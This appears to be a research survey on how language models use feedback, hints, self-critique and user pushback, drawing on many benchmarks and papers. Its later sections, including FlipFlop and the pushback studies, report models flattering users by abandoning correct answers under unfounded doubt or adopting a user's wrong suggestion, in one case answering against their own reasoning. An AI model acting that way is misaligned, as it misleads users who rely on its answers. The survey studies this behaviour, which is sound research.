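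The nine tasks included MATH-500, MMLU and AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a demanding high school competition. Jiang and colleagues also tested the Llama models when the only feedback was that the answer was wrong. Explanations helped considerably. With them, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than without them, though that is a difference of only eight problems. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it scored 96.5% with explanations, a gain of 10.6 points.

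The GPQA result also shows that models can use even the simplest feedback badly. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong answer would solve every question within four attempts. Maverick had solved about 86% of the questions after ten rounds in which the user said only that the answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even when told that these were wrong.

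Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. The researchers estimated a target accuracy, the score a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below this target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. In one artificial task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers as if the digits were hexadecimal (base 16), and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini's explanations were less reliable in that task, which lowered the target, but the models still missed it.

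Another model, o4-mini, then classified the problems that the two Claude versions had still not solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task, to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and up to 31% to poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Some of the percentages are based on very few problems. For Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning on GPQA, the split was 85.7% to 14.3%, which would fit six problems to one.

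Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", a stronger term than the evidence supports. It covers both models that ignore good advice and models that interpret it correctly but can't carry out the calculation. In some cases, there may even have been good reason to keep the original answer. One of the published examples asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat varieties made the movement famous. Wheat was wrong according to the answer key, and the feedback was to look for the cereal that breeders first targeted for higher yields. That hint does little to rule out wheat, and the model gave the same answer again.

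The researchers tried to stop the models from repeating wrong answers by making their word choices more random with each round. The answers became more varied, but hardly any more of them were correct. The researchers then generated 25 answers in each round and discarded those that repeated an earlier wrong answer. Scores on both multiple-choice and open questions improved but stayed below the target. The improvement suggests that repetition was part of the problem.

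Jiang and colleagues also tested four possible causes:

- **Overconfidence.** They measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to the words of its first answer. On five-digit multiplication, this did not predict whether the model later corrected itself.
- **Familiar subjects.** A model might cling to what it has read often. The researchers used Wikipedia page views as a measure of how familiar a subject was, and found no consistent relationship with later accuracy.
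- **Long solutions.** Problems that needed more reasoning steps were not clearly more resistant to feedback.
- **Especially hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, with little overlap, so the questions alone can't be responsible.

These tests make simple versions of the four explanations unlikely but do not rule them out. For example, the probability a model assigns to its words is only a rough measure of how strongly it holds to an answer.

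The solver reread all its failed attempts in every round, and these may also have misled it. Laban and Hayashi's conversations suggest that models rely too heavily on what they have already written, and *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that the smallest coding models did worse when they could see a failed program. Giving the solver the feedback without the failed attempts would test this directly. The result is hard to predict, because the Gemma models in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment did better when they could see more of the conversation.

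### Complaints from real users

Teachers in these experiments write careful comments on problems with known answers. Real users' complaints are often shorter, and they may be wrong or just reflect different tastes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined whether such complaints still help.

They collected complaints from ShareLM, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They then used a language model to remove the complaints that reflected a personal preference or situation, which were about half. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan, acting on that complaint would not improve the recipe for everyone. The remaining complaints should apply to anyone asking the same question.

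Two models then revised 1,000 of the criticized replies. Each wrote one revision after reading the complaint and another with only a general instruction to improve the reply. The second revision is the baseline, since it shows which problems the model can find by itself. A judge model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The share of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions that did so rose from 70% without the complaint to 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B, it rose from 26% to 53%.

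Qwen, the smaller model, gained more points, but it had more room to improve because it resolved fewer problems without the complaint. The net improvement was about 63% of the problems Gemini failed to resolve without the complaint, and 36% of those Qwen failed to resolve. By this measure, Gemini made better use of what users told it.

These figures are uncertain because the judge agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations, scoring only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some complaints, such as "Are you sure?", don't reveal what a correct answer would be, so the judge could not check whether the revision was right. The comparison also favors the revision written with the complaint, since the judge checked both revisions against that complaint.

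For a more controlled test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. They had a model write four flawed versions of each answer, each with a single error of a different type, for a total of 2,000. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users deletes everyone. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was 0.81 in this test. The researchers also varied how much the simulated user revealed, using a smaller sample of 400 answers for the two weaker kinds of feedback. The table gives the percentage of errors that each model corrected.

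| Model | No feedback | Only "wrong" | Names the problem | States the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

Telling either model only that its answer was wrong produced about a third of the improvement that came from stating the fix. Even when the user said exactly what to change, Qwen3 8B failed to correct about a fifth of the errors. A weak student model can therefore limit the gain even when the task requires little more than following an instruction.

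Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a reason other studies may have missed the value of such complaints. They asked a judge model which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. On the real conversations where only the revision based on the complaint had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The labels for these cases come from the same unreliable judgments, but the judge also did poorly on the inserted errors, where it chose the corrected Gemini answer only 55% of the time. Revisions written without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seems to have favored this. A test that relies on such preferences can therefore make feedback look useless even when it corrects real errors. In mathematics, a verifier avoids this problem because it checks only the answer.

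## Hints: how much help a model needs, and when help gives the answer away

A teacher's comment on a wrong answer often contains a hint. Hints graded from weak to strong can reveal differences between models that all fail without help, but the results mean little if a hint gives the answer away.

### A ladder of hints

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so the bases are 21 and 49 and the answer is 70. A model may expand 97 in base b incorrectly and conclude that no such base exists. A researcher could then offer four hints, one at a time.

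| Rung | Hint |
|---|---|
| 1. Restate the goal | Find every base above 9 in which the division leaves no remainder, then add those bases |
| 2. Name a method | Rewrite both numbers in terms of b, then simplify the division |
| 3. Give the first step | The numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7 |
| 4. Give an intermediate result | b + 7 must divide 56 |

Suppose models A and B both fail without help, so each has a single-turn score of zero. Model A solves the problem at rung 2, doing all the algebra once it knows how to begin. Model B needs the divisors of 56 to finish, so it succeeds only at rung 4. The lowest sufficient rung records this difference, and averaging it over many problems gives a score for each model.

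Each new hint also gives the model another attempt, so a model that ignores every hint may still succeed by luck. A safer method is to run the model several times at each hint level, always in a new conversation, and compare the success rates.

The choice of hint levels is somewhat arbitrary. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes levels of hints that give a concept, a strategy, a formula and a first calculation, and its developers record the lowest level the model needs. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) has eight levels, from encouragement to a full solution, and uses them to limit what a programming tutor may reveal. Models tested on different scales therefore can't be compared by the level of hint they need.

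*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring help in bits. The model writes a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each option, and a guide that has the solution picks one. If the model gave that option probability p, the help amounts to −log₂ p bits. An option with a probability of one in eight gives 3 bits of help, and one with a probability near 1 gives almost none. Wen and colleagues prove that a model that needs K bits on average would have a probability of at least 2^−K of succeeding without the guide.

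In a test of the method on the main ideas of 87 recent deep learning papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of guidance, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. The test did not include mathematics, but the same accounting would apply. Answers in AIME, the high school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so giving the answer to a model that has no idea what it is takes about 10 bits. Guidance of more than 10 bits contains more information than the answer.

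### Separating models that score near zero

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that hints can distinguish between weak models. They chose seven models that solve between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems without help, and ran each one 4,096 times on every problem to find their true ranking. Then they tested whether a single run per problem could recover that ranking if the model first saw part of a worked solution.

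One run with hints ranked the models better than one run without hints, an improvement equivalent to putting three or four more of the 21 pairs of models in the right order. It took about five runs without hints to do as well. The result was similar for seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

More help did not always make the ranking of models more accurate. On AIME, the ranking was most accurate when models saw the first 70% of the solution, and much less accurate when they saw all of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking kept improving up to the full solution. The type of hint also affected how scores rose. When the solution was revealed from the beginning, scores changed little until models had seen most of it, but they rose steadily when the researchers hid random words and gradually revealed more of them.

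Scores with hints also help predict how larger models will score without them. Van Adrichem and colleagues used small models' scores to forecast the unaided score of the largest model in the same family. The median error was 4.3 points when the small models had hints and 21 points when they did not. This suggests that hinted scores reflect some of the same ability as unaided ones.

### A good hint that was not enough

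A hint can also show where a model's difficulty lies. In 2023, the mathematician William Hart asked GPT-4 to prove that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + 4√(1 + …))))

*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes Hart's account of the session, in which GPT-4 kept treating the expression under each root as the same. It would write both 3 = √(1 + 2A) and 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3A)), although A has to be 4 in the first equation and 5 in the second.

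Hart's hint was to start from the value 3, remove one root at a time and look for a pattern. Squaring both sides gives 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the next root must equal 4. Squaring again gives 16 = 1 + 3 × 5, so the one after that must equal 5, and then 25 = 1 + 4 × 6. The pattern continues because n² = 1 + (n − 1)(n + 1). A full proof must also show that the infinite expression converges to 3, but the pattern is the main step.

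GPT-4 readily followed the suggestion but made algebraic and numerical errors in every attempt. Hart concluded that high school algebra often held it back more than the depth of the mathematics. GPT-4 couldn't carry out the right plan even when given it, so at least part of its failure was in execution. Without the hint, that failure could have looked like a lack of ideas. This is one expert's account of an old model's attempts at one problem, and Hart also found that GPT-4 was poor at planning.

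Van Adrichem and colleagues found a more extreme case in Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing amounts of computation. They showed the models complete GSM8K solutions with only the final answer removed. On a problem like Natalia's clips, the model then has little left to do but add 48 and 24. The smaller Delphi models still got at most 12% right, and a stronger hint of the same kind could hardly have helped them.

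### Few benchmarks grade their hints

Educational psychologists call it dynamic assessment when they test learners by the help they need. Hardly anyone seems to have applied it to language models under that name, and most recent work on graded hints uses them for training instead. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. A hint can help some attempts succeed. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models with five levels of hints or with growing portions of a solution.

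Some benchmarks compare scores with and without hints. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where people post them for one another. About a fifth include hints by the puzzle's author. The researchers tested two models on a sample of 255 puzzles, with and without these hints.

| Model | Puzzles with hints available | Solved with hints | Solved without |
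|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 50.0% | 35.0% |

With hints, GPT-6.1 solved four more puzzles and Opus 5.5 solved six more. Nearly all of the gain came from puzzles with at least two hints. Some puzzles had no hints, so their prompts were identical in both runs. Overall accuracy on these changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. The hints probably helped, but the sample is too small to say how much. The models also saw all the hints at once, so we can't tell from this test how many they needed.

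*HintMR* (2026) found that the effect of a hint depends on its source. On 74 problems from MATH-500, hints from a large model raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 75.7% to 85.1%, while hints from one small model cut it to 54.1%. On 15 AIME problems, Qwen solved two with or without the large model's hints.

### How a hint gives the answer away

Someone who knows the solution can write better hints, but may also give the solution away. In the problem about bases, a teacher might say that the answer is 70 or, less obviously, that the bases are 21 and 49, which leaves only an addition. Some hints reveal part of the answer by design. The visual word puzzles in *Eye-Q* (2026) come with optional hints that give the length of the answer or some of its letters. With these hints, a model may solve the puzzle by completing the word without understanding the picture.

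Researchers usually start by instructing the teacher not to reveal the answer. The instructions in *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) limit hints to three sentences and forbid naming the correct option or number. When the question is whether a sentence about sports is plausible, they also ban the words "plausible" and "implausible". *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) adds a scoring guide that gives low marks to hints containing the answer or key numbers.

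A program can then search the hints for the answer, but it can flag harmless hints and miss ones that give the answer away. Van Adrichem and colleagues had a model rewrite worked solutions so that they stopped before the final step. A search found the answer's text in 177 of the 2,360 rewritten solutions, but only six of those stated the answer. In the others, the same number or word appeared for another reason. In the problem about bases, a search for "70" would miss the sentence about 21 and 49. A judge model can catch a hint like that, although its verdict depends on how much help counts as too much.

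Researchers can also compare the hints with a message that contains only the answer. Almost any model can copy an answer, so this message should bring weak and strong models to nearly the same score. If a teacher's hints do the same, copying is a likely explanation. In a related control, Van Adrichem and colleagues revealed only the answer in a random share of runs. This gave worse forecasts than partial solutions did, so the partial solutions must have provided something more useful than occasional access to the answer.

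The most direct control is a variant problem. After the model answers 70, the researcher can ask for the sum of the bases above 9 in which 15 divides 95. The same method shows that b + 5 must divide 40, so the bases are 15 and 35 and their sum is 50. A model that only copied 70 will fail. The researcher also needs to know how often the model solves the variant without the earlier hints, since the variant may be easier than the original problem. No published test of graded hints seems to include this control.

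### Teachers who know the answer

Most teachers in the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues had no access to the answer. In an additional test, the researchers gave teachers the answer, using four Gemma 4 models as both students and teachers. On Codeforces, the teacher received a complete reference program instead of a short answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over all ten attempts.

| Benchmark | Teacher without the answer | Teacher with the answer |
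|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 42.8% | 47.5% |
| Codeforces | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| Linguini | 15.1% | 33.1% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30.3% | 32.8% |

Giving the teacher the correct answer helped most on Linguini's language puzzles, where the share solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. Cupiał and colleagues suggest that this helps when the teacher could not otherwise work out the correct answer. On Codeforces, the teacher already had the results of running the student's program, so the reference program added little. In mathematics, a full solution was no better than the answer alone, at 47.1%.

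The gain on Linguini could also come from teachers leaking answers. Cupiał and colleagues had a judge model check teachers' messages on Linguini and Omni-MATH, and it found leaks in at most 5% of any teacher's messages. But a student who fails every time receives nine messages over ten attempts. If each message has an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of such conversations contain at least one leak. The true share is probably lower, because 5% was the highest rate, but it is still large enough that the audit can't rule out leaks as a major cause of the improvement. A count of leaks per conversation would have been more useful.

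### Training models to use guidance

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models use guidance from a teacher and whether training can improve this. The teacher sees the solution or the results of hidden tests and comments on each wrong answer. The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from this extra information.

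The researchers first tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, without additional training, on difficult mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. All four left many problems unsolved after several rounds of guidance. Larger Gemini models generally did better than smaller ones. On HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on the first attempt, but GPT-5 improved more.

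Klissarov and colleagues then trained the small model Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it solved a problem before the turns ran out. Its first-attempt score improved about as much as with ordinary single-turn training, but its lead over the single-turn version grew with each turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained the same way on a private set of mathematics problems, scored nearly as high as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2.

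The skill also transferred to other subjects. The table gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a teacher's help, after training only on mathematics.

| Benchmark | No extra training | Single-turn training | Training with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Klissarov and colleagues also tried ten tasks without a teacher, including Wordle, poker and finding a way through a maze. Scores rose by 4.8 points on average, but the transfer was uneven. The maze and a puzzle about grouping related words accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, and the score on a code-editing task fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

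Klissarov and colleagues report no repeated-attempt baseline, so their results don't show whether the models learned to use guidance better or to vary their guesses more. In one published conversation, the untrained Flash model repeated the same wrong answer twice despite the teacher's corrections, while the trained version changed its approach and succeeded on the third attempt. But a model that stops repeating itself would also gain more from plain retries, even if it ignored what the teacher wrote.

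The check for leaks flagged only 0.3% of cases, but it looked for messages that revealed the solution and could miss partial leaks. In one conversation, the trained model's reasoning mentions a hint to reconsider solutions that approach 1, and its correct final answer was 1 + 1/√(x − t). If the model described the hint accurately, the teacher had supplied the first term.

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained models with comments on failed attempts. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, their model outperformed models trained in other ways at every turn of a conversation with GPT-4o as the teacher. However, it was already ahead on the first attempt, and its improvement leveled off in later turns. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's comments had by then become the main limit on further improvement.

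## Asked to think again: self-critique and unfounded doubt

Unlike a hint, a request to check an answer or a user's "Are you sure?" adds no facts about the problem. In self-critique, the model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. In pushback, a user doubts or contradicts the answer, whether or not it is right. Either can lead the model to correct a wrong answer or to replace a right one with a wrong one.

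### Corrected and abandoned answers

The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model changes to right ones, and the abandonment rate is the share of right first answers that it changes to wrong ones. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, then reviews its answers, correcting a quarter of the wrong ones and abandoning a tenth of the right ones. It gains 5 right answers and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 77%, although its correction rate is much higher than its abandonment rate.

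Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If A is the initial accuracy, c the correction rate and a the abandonment rate, accuracy changes by

(1 − A) × c − A × a

A review is less likely to help a model that is already accurate, because the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. At 80% accuracy, a review raises accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than four times a, the share of right answers it makes wrong. At 95%, c must be more than 19 times a. A model that starts at 50%, with the same rates as in the example, would rise to 57.5%.

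In one of Zhang's runs, Phi-4-reasoning-plus first solved 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. On review, it corrected 27% of its errors and abandoned only 2.5% of its right answers, yet its total fell to 1,216. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after review because none of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change was close to zero in both cases, so only the two rates distinguish the model that revised its work from the one that left it alone.

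### How the early gains disappeared

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which a model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, several times if necessary. Other groups reported large gains from similar methods. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that such gains came largely from how the tests were set up.

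Some earlier studies checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model could never abandon a right answer. With this rule, the model in the example above would appear to improve from 80% to 85%, but without it, the model would fall to 77%. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the rule, for up to two rounds of review. CommonsenseQA, the other benchmark in the table, has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

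| | First answer | Review, stopping when right | Review without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing could produce most of the rise to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA without any self-critique. Each question has five options, so a program that tried two of the remaining four at random after each wrong answer would fix about half of the errors and reach 87.9%.

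Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in one of the Self-Refine experiments, where the model had to write text using a given list of concepts. The instructions for the revision described the task more fully than those for the first attempt. When they reran the experiment with the original instructions, self-critique raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first request, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1.

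Self-critique also takes extra computation, since two rounds require five calls to the model. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 82.5% with a majority vote of three independent answers. A vote doesn't need the answer key, but a loop that stops at the right answer does.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K after one review when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain why. Zhang found the same tendency in eleven newer models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. All five wordings lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A model may treat a request for a review as a sign that its answer was wrong, which would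 make self-critique partly a reaction to doubt.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, suspected that self-critique works when an answer is easier to check than to find. Their clearest case is SAT, a type of logic problem in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list. They compared SAT with the reasoning tasks in BBEH and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

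They report changed answers as a share of all questions. The table converts these figures into the correction rate, followed by the abandonment rate.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 19% / 52% |
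| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT and BBEH, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0.5% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and gave up almost none of their right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the four weaker models gave up more than half of their right answers. But they had started with scores between 9.5% and 16.5%, so they had few right answers to lose, and their scores still rose by 2.5 to 7 points. With scores this low on multiple-choice questions, they were probably guessing much of the time, so these gains are poor evidence that they found their mistakes.

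Stav and colleagues did not compare self-critique with a majority vote or with fresh attempts, so part of the improvement on tasks other than SAT could come from the extra computation. This is less of a concern on SAT, where the near absence of abandoned answers suggests that the models could tell good solutions from bad ones. Scores also tended to improve more on the BBEH tasks that judge models rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

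Review lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. Where accuracy rose, a large gain can mean that something went wrong with the first answer. The largest gain on GSM8K was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is far below this model's normal score on GSM8K, so many of the first answers may have been incomplete or badly formatted. Review also changed 19% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones.

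### RefineBench: revising alone and with guidance

People often ask for a better version of a text, a task that doesn't have one right answer as school problems and logic puzzles do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 models on 1,000 problems of both kinds. About a third are in mathematics, and others come from sources such as the California bar exam and essay tests at South Korean universities. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the problem's list of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

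Each model had five turns, for a first answer and up to four revisions. In self-refinement, it received no comments and could decide to stop. In guided refinement, feedback after each turn listed the criteria it had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
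| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that leading models can fix problems but struggle to find them. However, the comparison favors guided revision, because the guidance consists of the same criteria that determine the score. Most checklists were also derived from a reference answer, so a criterion may give away part of the solution. A model revising a legal essay without guidance has to guess which points the examiners want, and it can miss some of them even if it has found every error in its essay.

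Another test partly separates these explanations. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist without telling it which criteria it had failed. It scored 75.8%, about 70% of the way from the unguided score to the guided one. Most of the benefit of guidance therefore came from knowing what the graders were looking for. The remaining 19 points came when the model was told which criteria it had failed.

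When DeepSeek-R1 revised its answers on its own, the share of all criteria it met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%, a decline that the pass rate does not show. Most of the decline came between the second and third turns, when it lost 43% of the criteria it had met and fixed 14% of those it had missed. Its reasoning was about 70% shorter after the first turn, and in one published example it mostly confirmed that its earlier solution was consistent instead of trying another approach.

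Models did not consistently revise their answers well in any group of subjects. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 improved its own answers on AIME 2024 but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. GPT-5 did poorly in law but better in mathematics.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it doesn't check what it has already written. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3".

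The blind spot is the fraction by which a model's success rate falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65% (1 − 28/80). Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models without extended reasoning, on errors ranging from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in GSM8K solutions.

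Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary training collections examined, the typical example contains no words signaling a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". Two large collections written by reasoning models have medians of 30 and 170 such words per example.

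Planted errors exaggerate how much the blind spot matters in practice, because they are often errors the model would never make. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Attributing the answer to someone else would therefore not help with most real mistakes, probably because the model lacks the knowledge or skill to see what is wrong. Cupiał and colleagues similarly found that a model's own comments add little, on average, to plain retries.

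### Trained checking in competition mathematics

Developers can also train a model to check its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes proofs and verifies them. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 separate assessments of each. It then revises proofs in response, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 assessments.

The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. When it could not solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Huang and Yang also reached gold-medal level in 2025 by using repeated verification and revision with models that were already public.

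These systems contradict the idea that a model can't improve its reasoning without outside feedback. But they don't show how much the revisions contribute, since choosing the best of 64 proofs would already help. They also use thousands of checks, whereas Huang and colleagues allowed two. A single check can pass a faulty proof or reject a correct one, and requiring 64 checks to agree makes it much less likely that a faulty proof passes.

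The 2023 verdict is therefore too broad as a claim about what models can do. It still holds fairly well in everyday use, when someone asks a model once or twice to check a difficult answer. Newer models tend to lose less accuracy than GPT-3.5 did, but they also gain little unless the answer is easy to check. For example, Gemini 3 Pro went from 80.9% to 82.3% on BBEH's open questions.

### The FlipFlop experiment

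Models change their answers more readily when the user asking them to think again sounds doubtful. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?* with a short conversation they call FlipFlop. The model chooses an answer to a classification question, such as whether an argument is logically valid. The user then challenges the answer, whether it was right or wrong. If the model's reply leaves its final choice unclear, the user asks for it once more.

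The experiment covered ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, with 67,640 conversations. Models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and "I don't think so, are you sure?" by 22.9, although neither contains any information about the question. A user's claim to have a doctorate in linguistics lowered it by 17.9 points.

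All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they weren't switching entirely at random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because 88% of its first answers had been right and because a new answer to a multiple-choice question can also be wrong. Mathematicians who worked with GPT-4 in the study by Collins and colleagues also saw it apologize for right answers.

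Laban and colleagues trained one small model on artificial conversations of this kind, which reduced its drop in accuracy by about 60%. Training can evidently make a model steadier, but we can't tell from the smaller drop in accuracy whether the model has also stopped correcting real mistakes.

### Pushback on facts and mathematics

Recent tests separate the effect of the user's doubt from that of any answer the user suggests. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5 7B, which answered 119 correctly. Tran then replayed each conversation with different follow-ups.

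| The user's follow-up | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| Names a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Names the right answer | 10 | 57 |

Expressing doubt alone made the model abandon 60% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones, which cut its accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. Suggesting an answer made the model more likely to give that answer, whether it was true or false. Asking again can't supply a fact that a model doesn't know, and starting a new chat corrected none of the 81 answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again.

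The model in this test is small, and models of similar size react very differently to pushback. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions from MMLU that each model had answered correctly even after the options were swapped. Pushback without any content changed 0.8% of these answers for Gemma 2 9B, 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Models that reason before they answer are better at keeping right answers when challenged. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested Qwen3 32B with eight objections in a row, including doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions. With reasoning on, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one at some point in 4.3% of cases on GSM8K, 12.0% on general knowledge questions and 17.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With reasoning off, the last two rates rose to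 30.1% and 37.1%. Answers to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems may be more stable because the model can redo the calculation and get the same number.

In about half of the multiple-choice cases where Qwen3 gave in, it still reached the right answer in its written reasoning. For example, after a single "Are you sure?" on a question about where tonsillar tissue is found, the model again concluded in its reasoning that option C was correct, then answered D. Li and colleagues tried to fix such cases by making the final answer match the reasoning, but this did more harm than good. By then, the reasoning often also contained the user's wrong suggestion.

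Evidence on the largest commercial models is more limited. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 20% of its right answers, while several older models abandoned none. The paper suggests that stronger models are more vulnerable, but with only 20 right answers per model, the 20% represents four changed answers.

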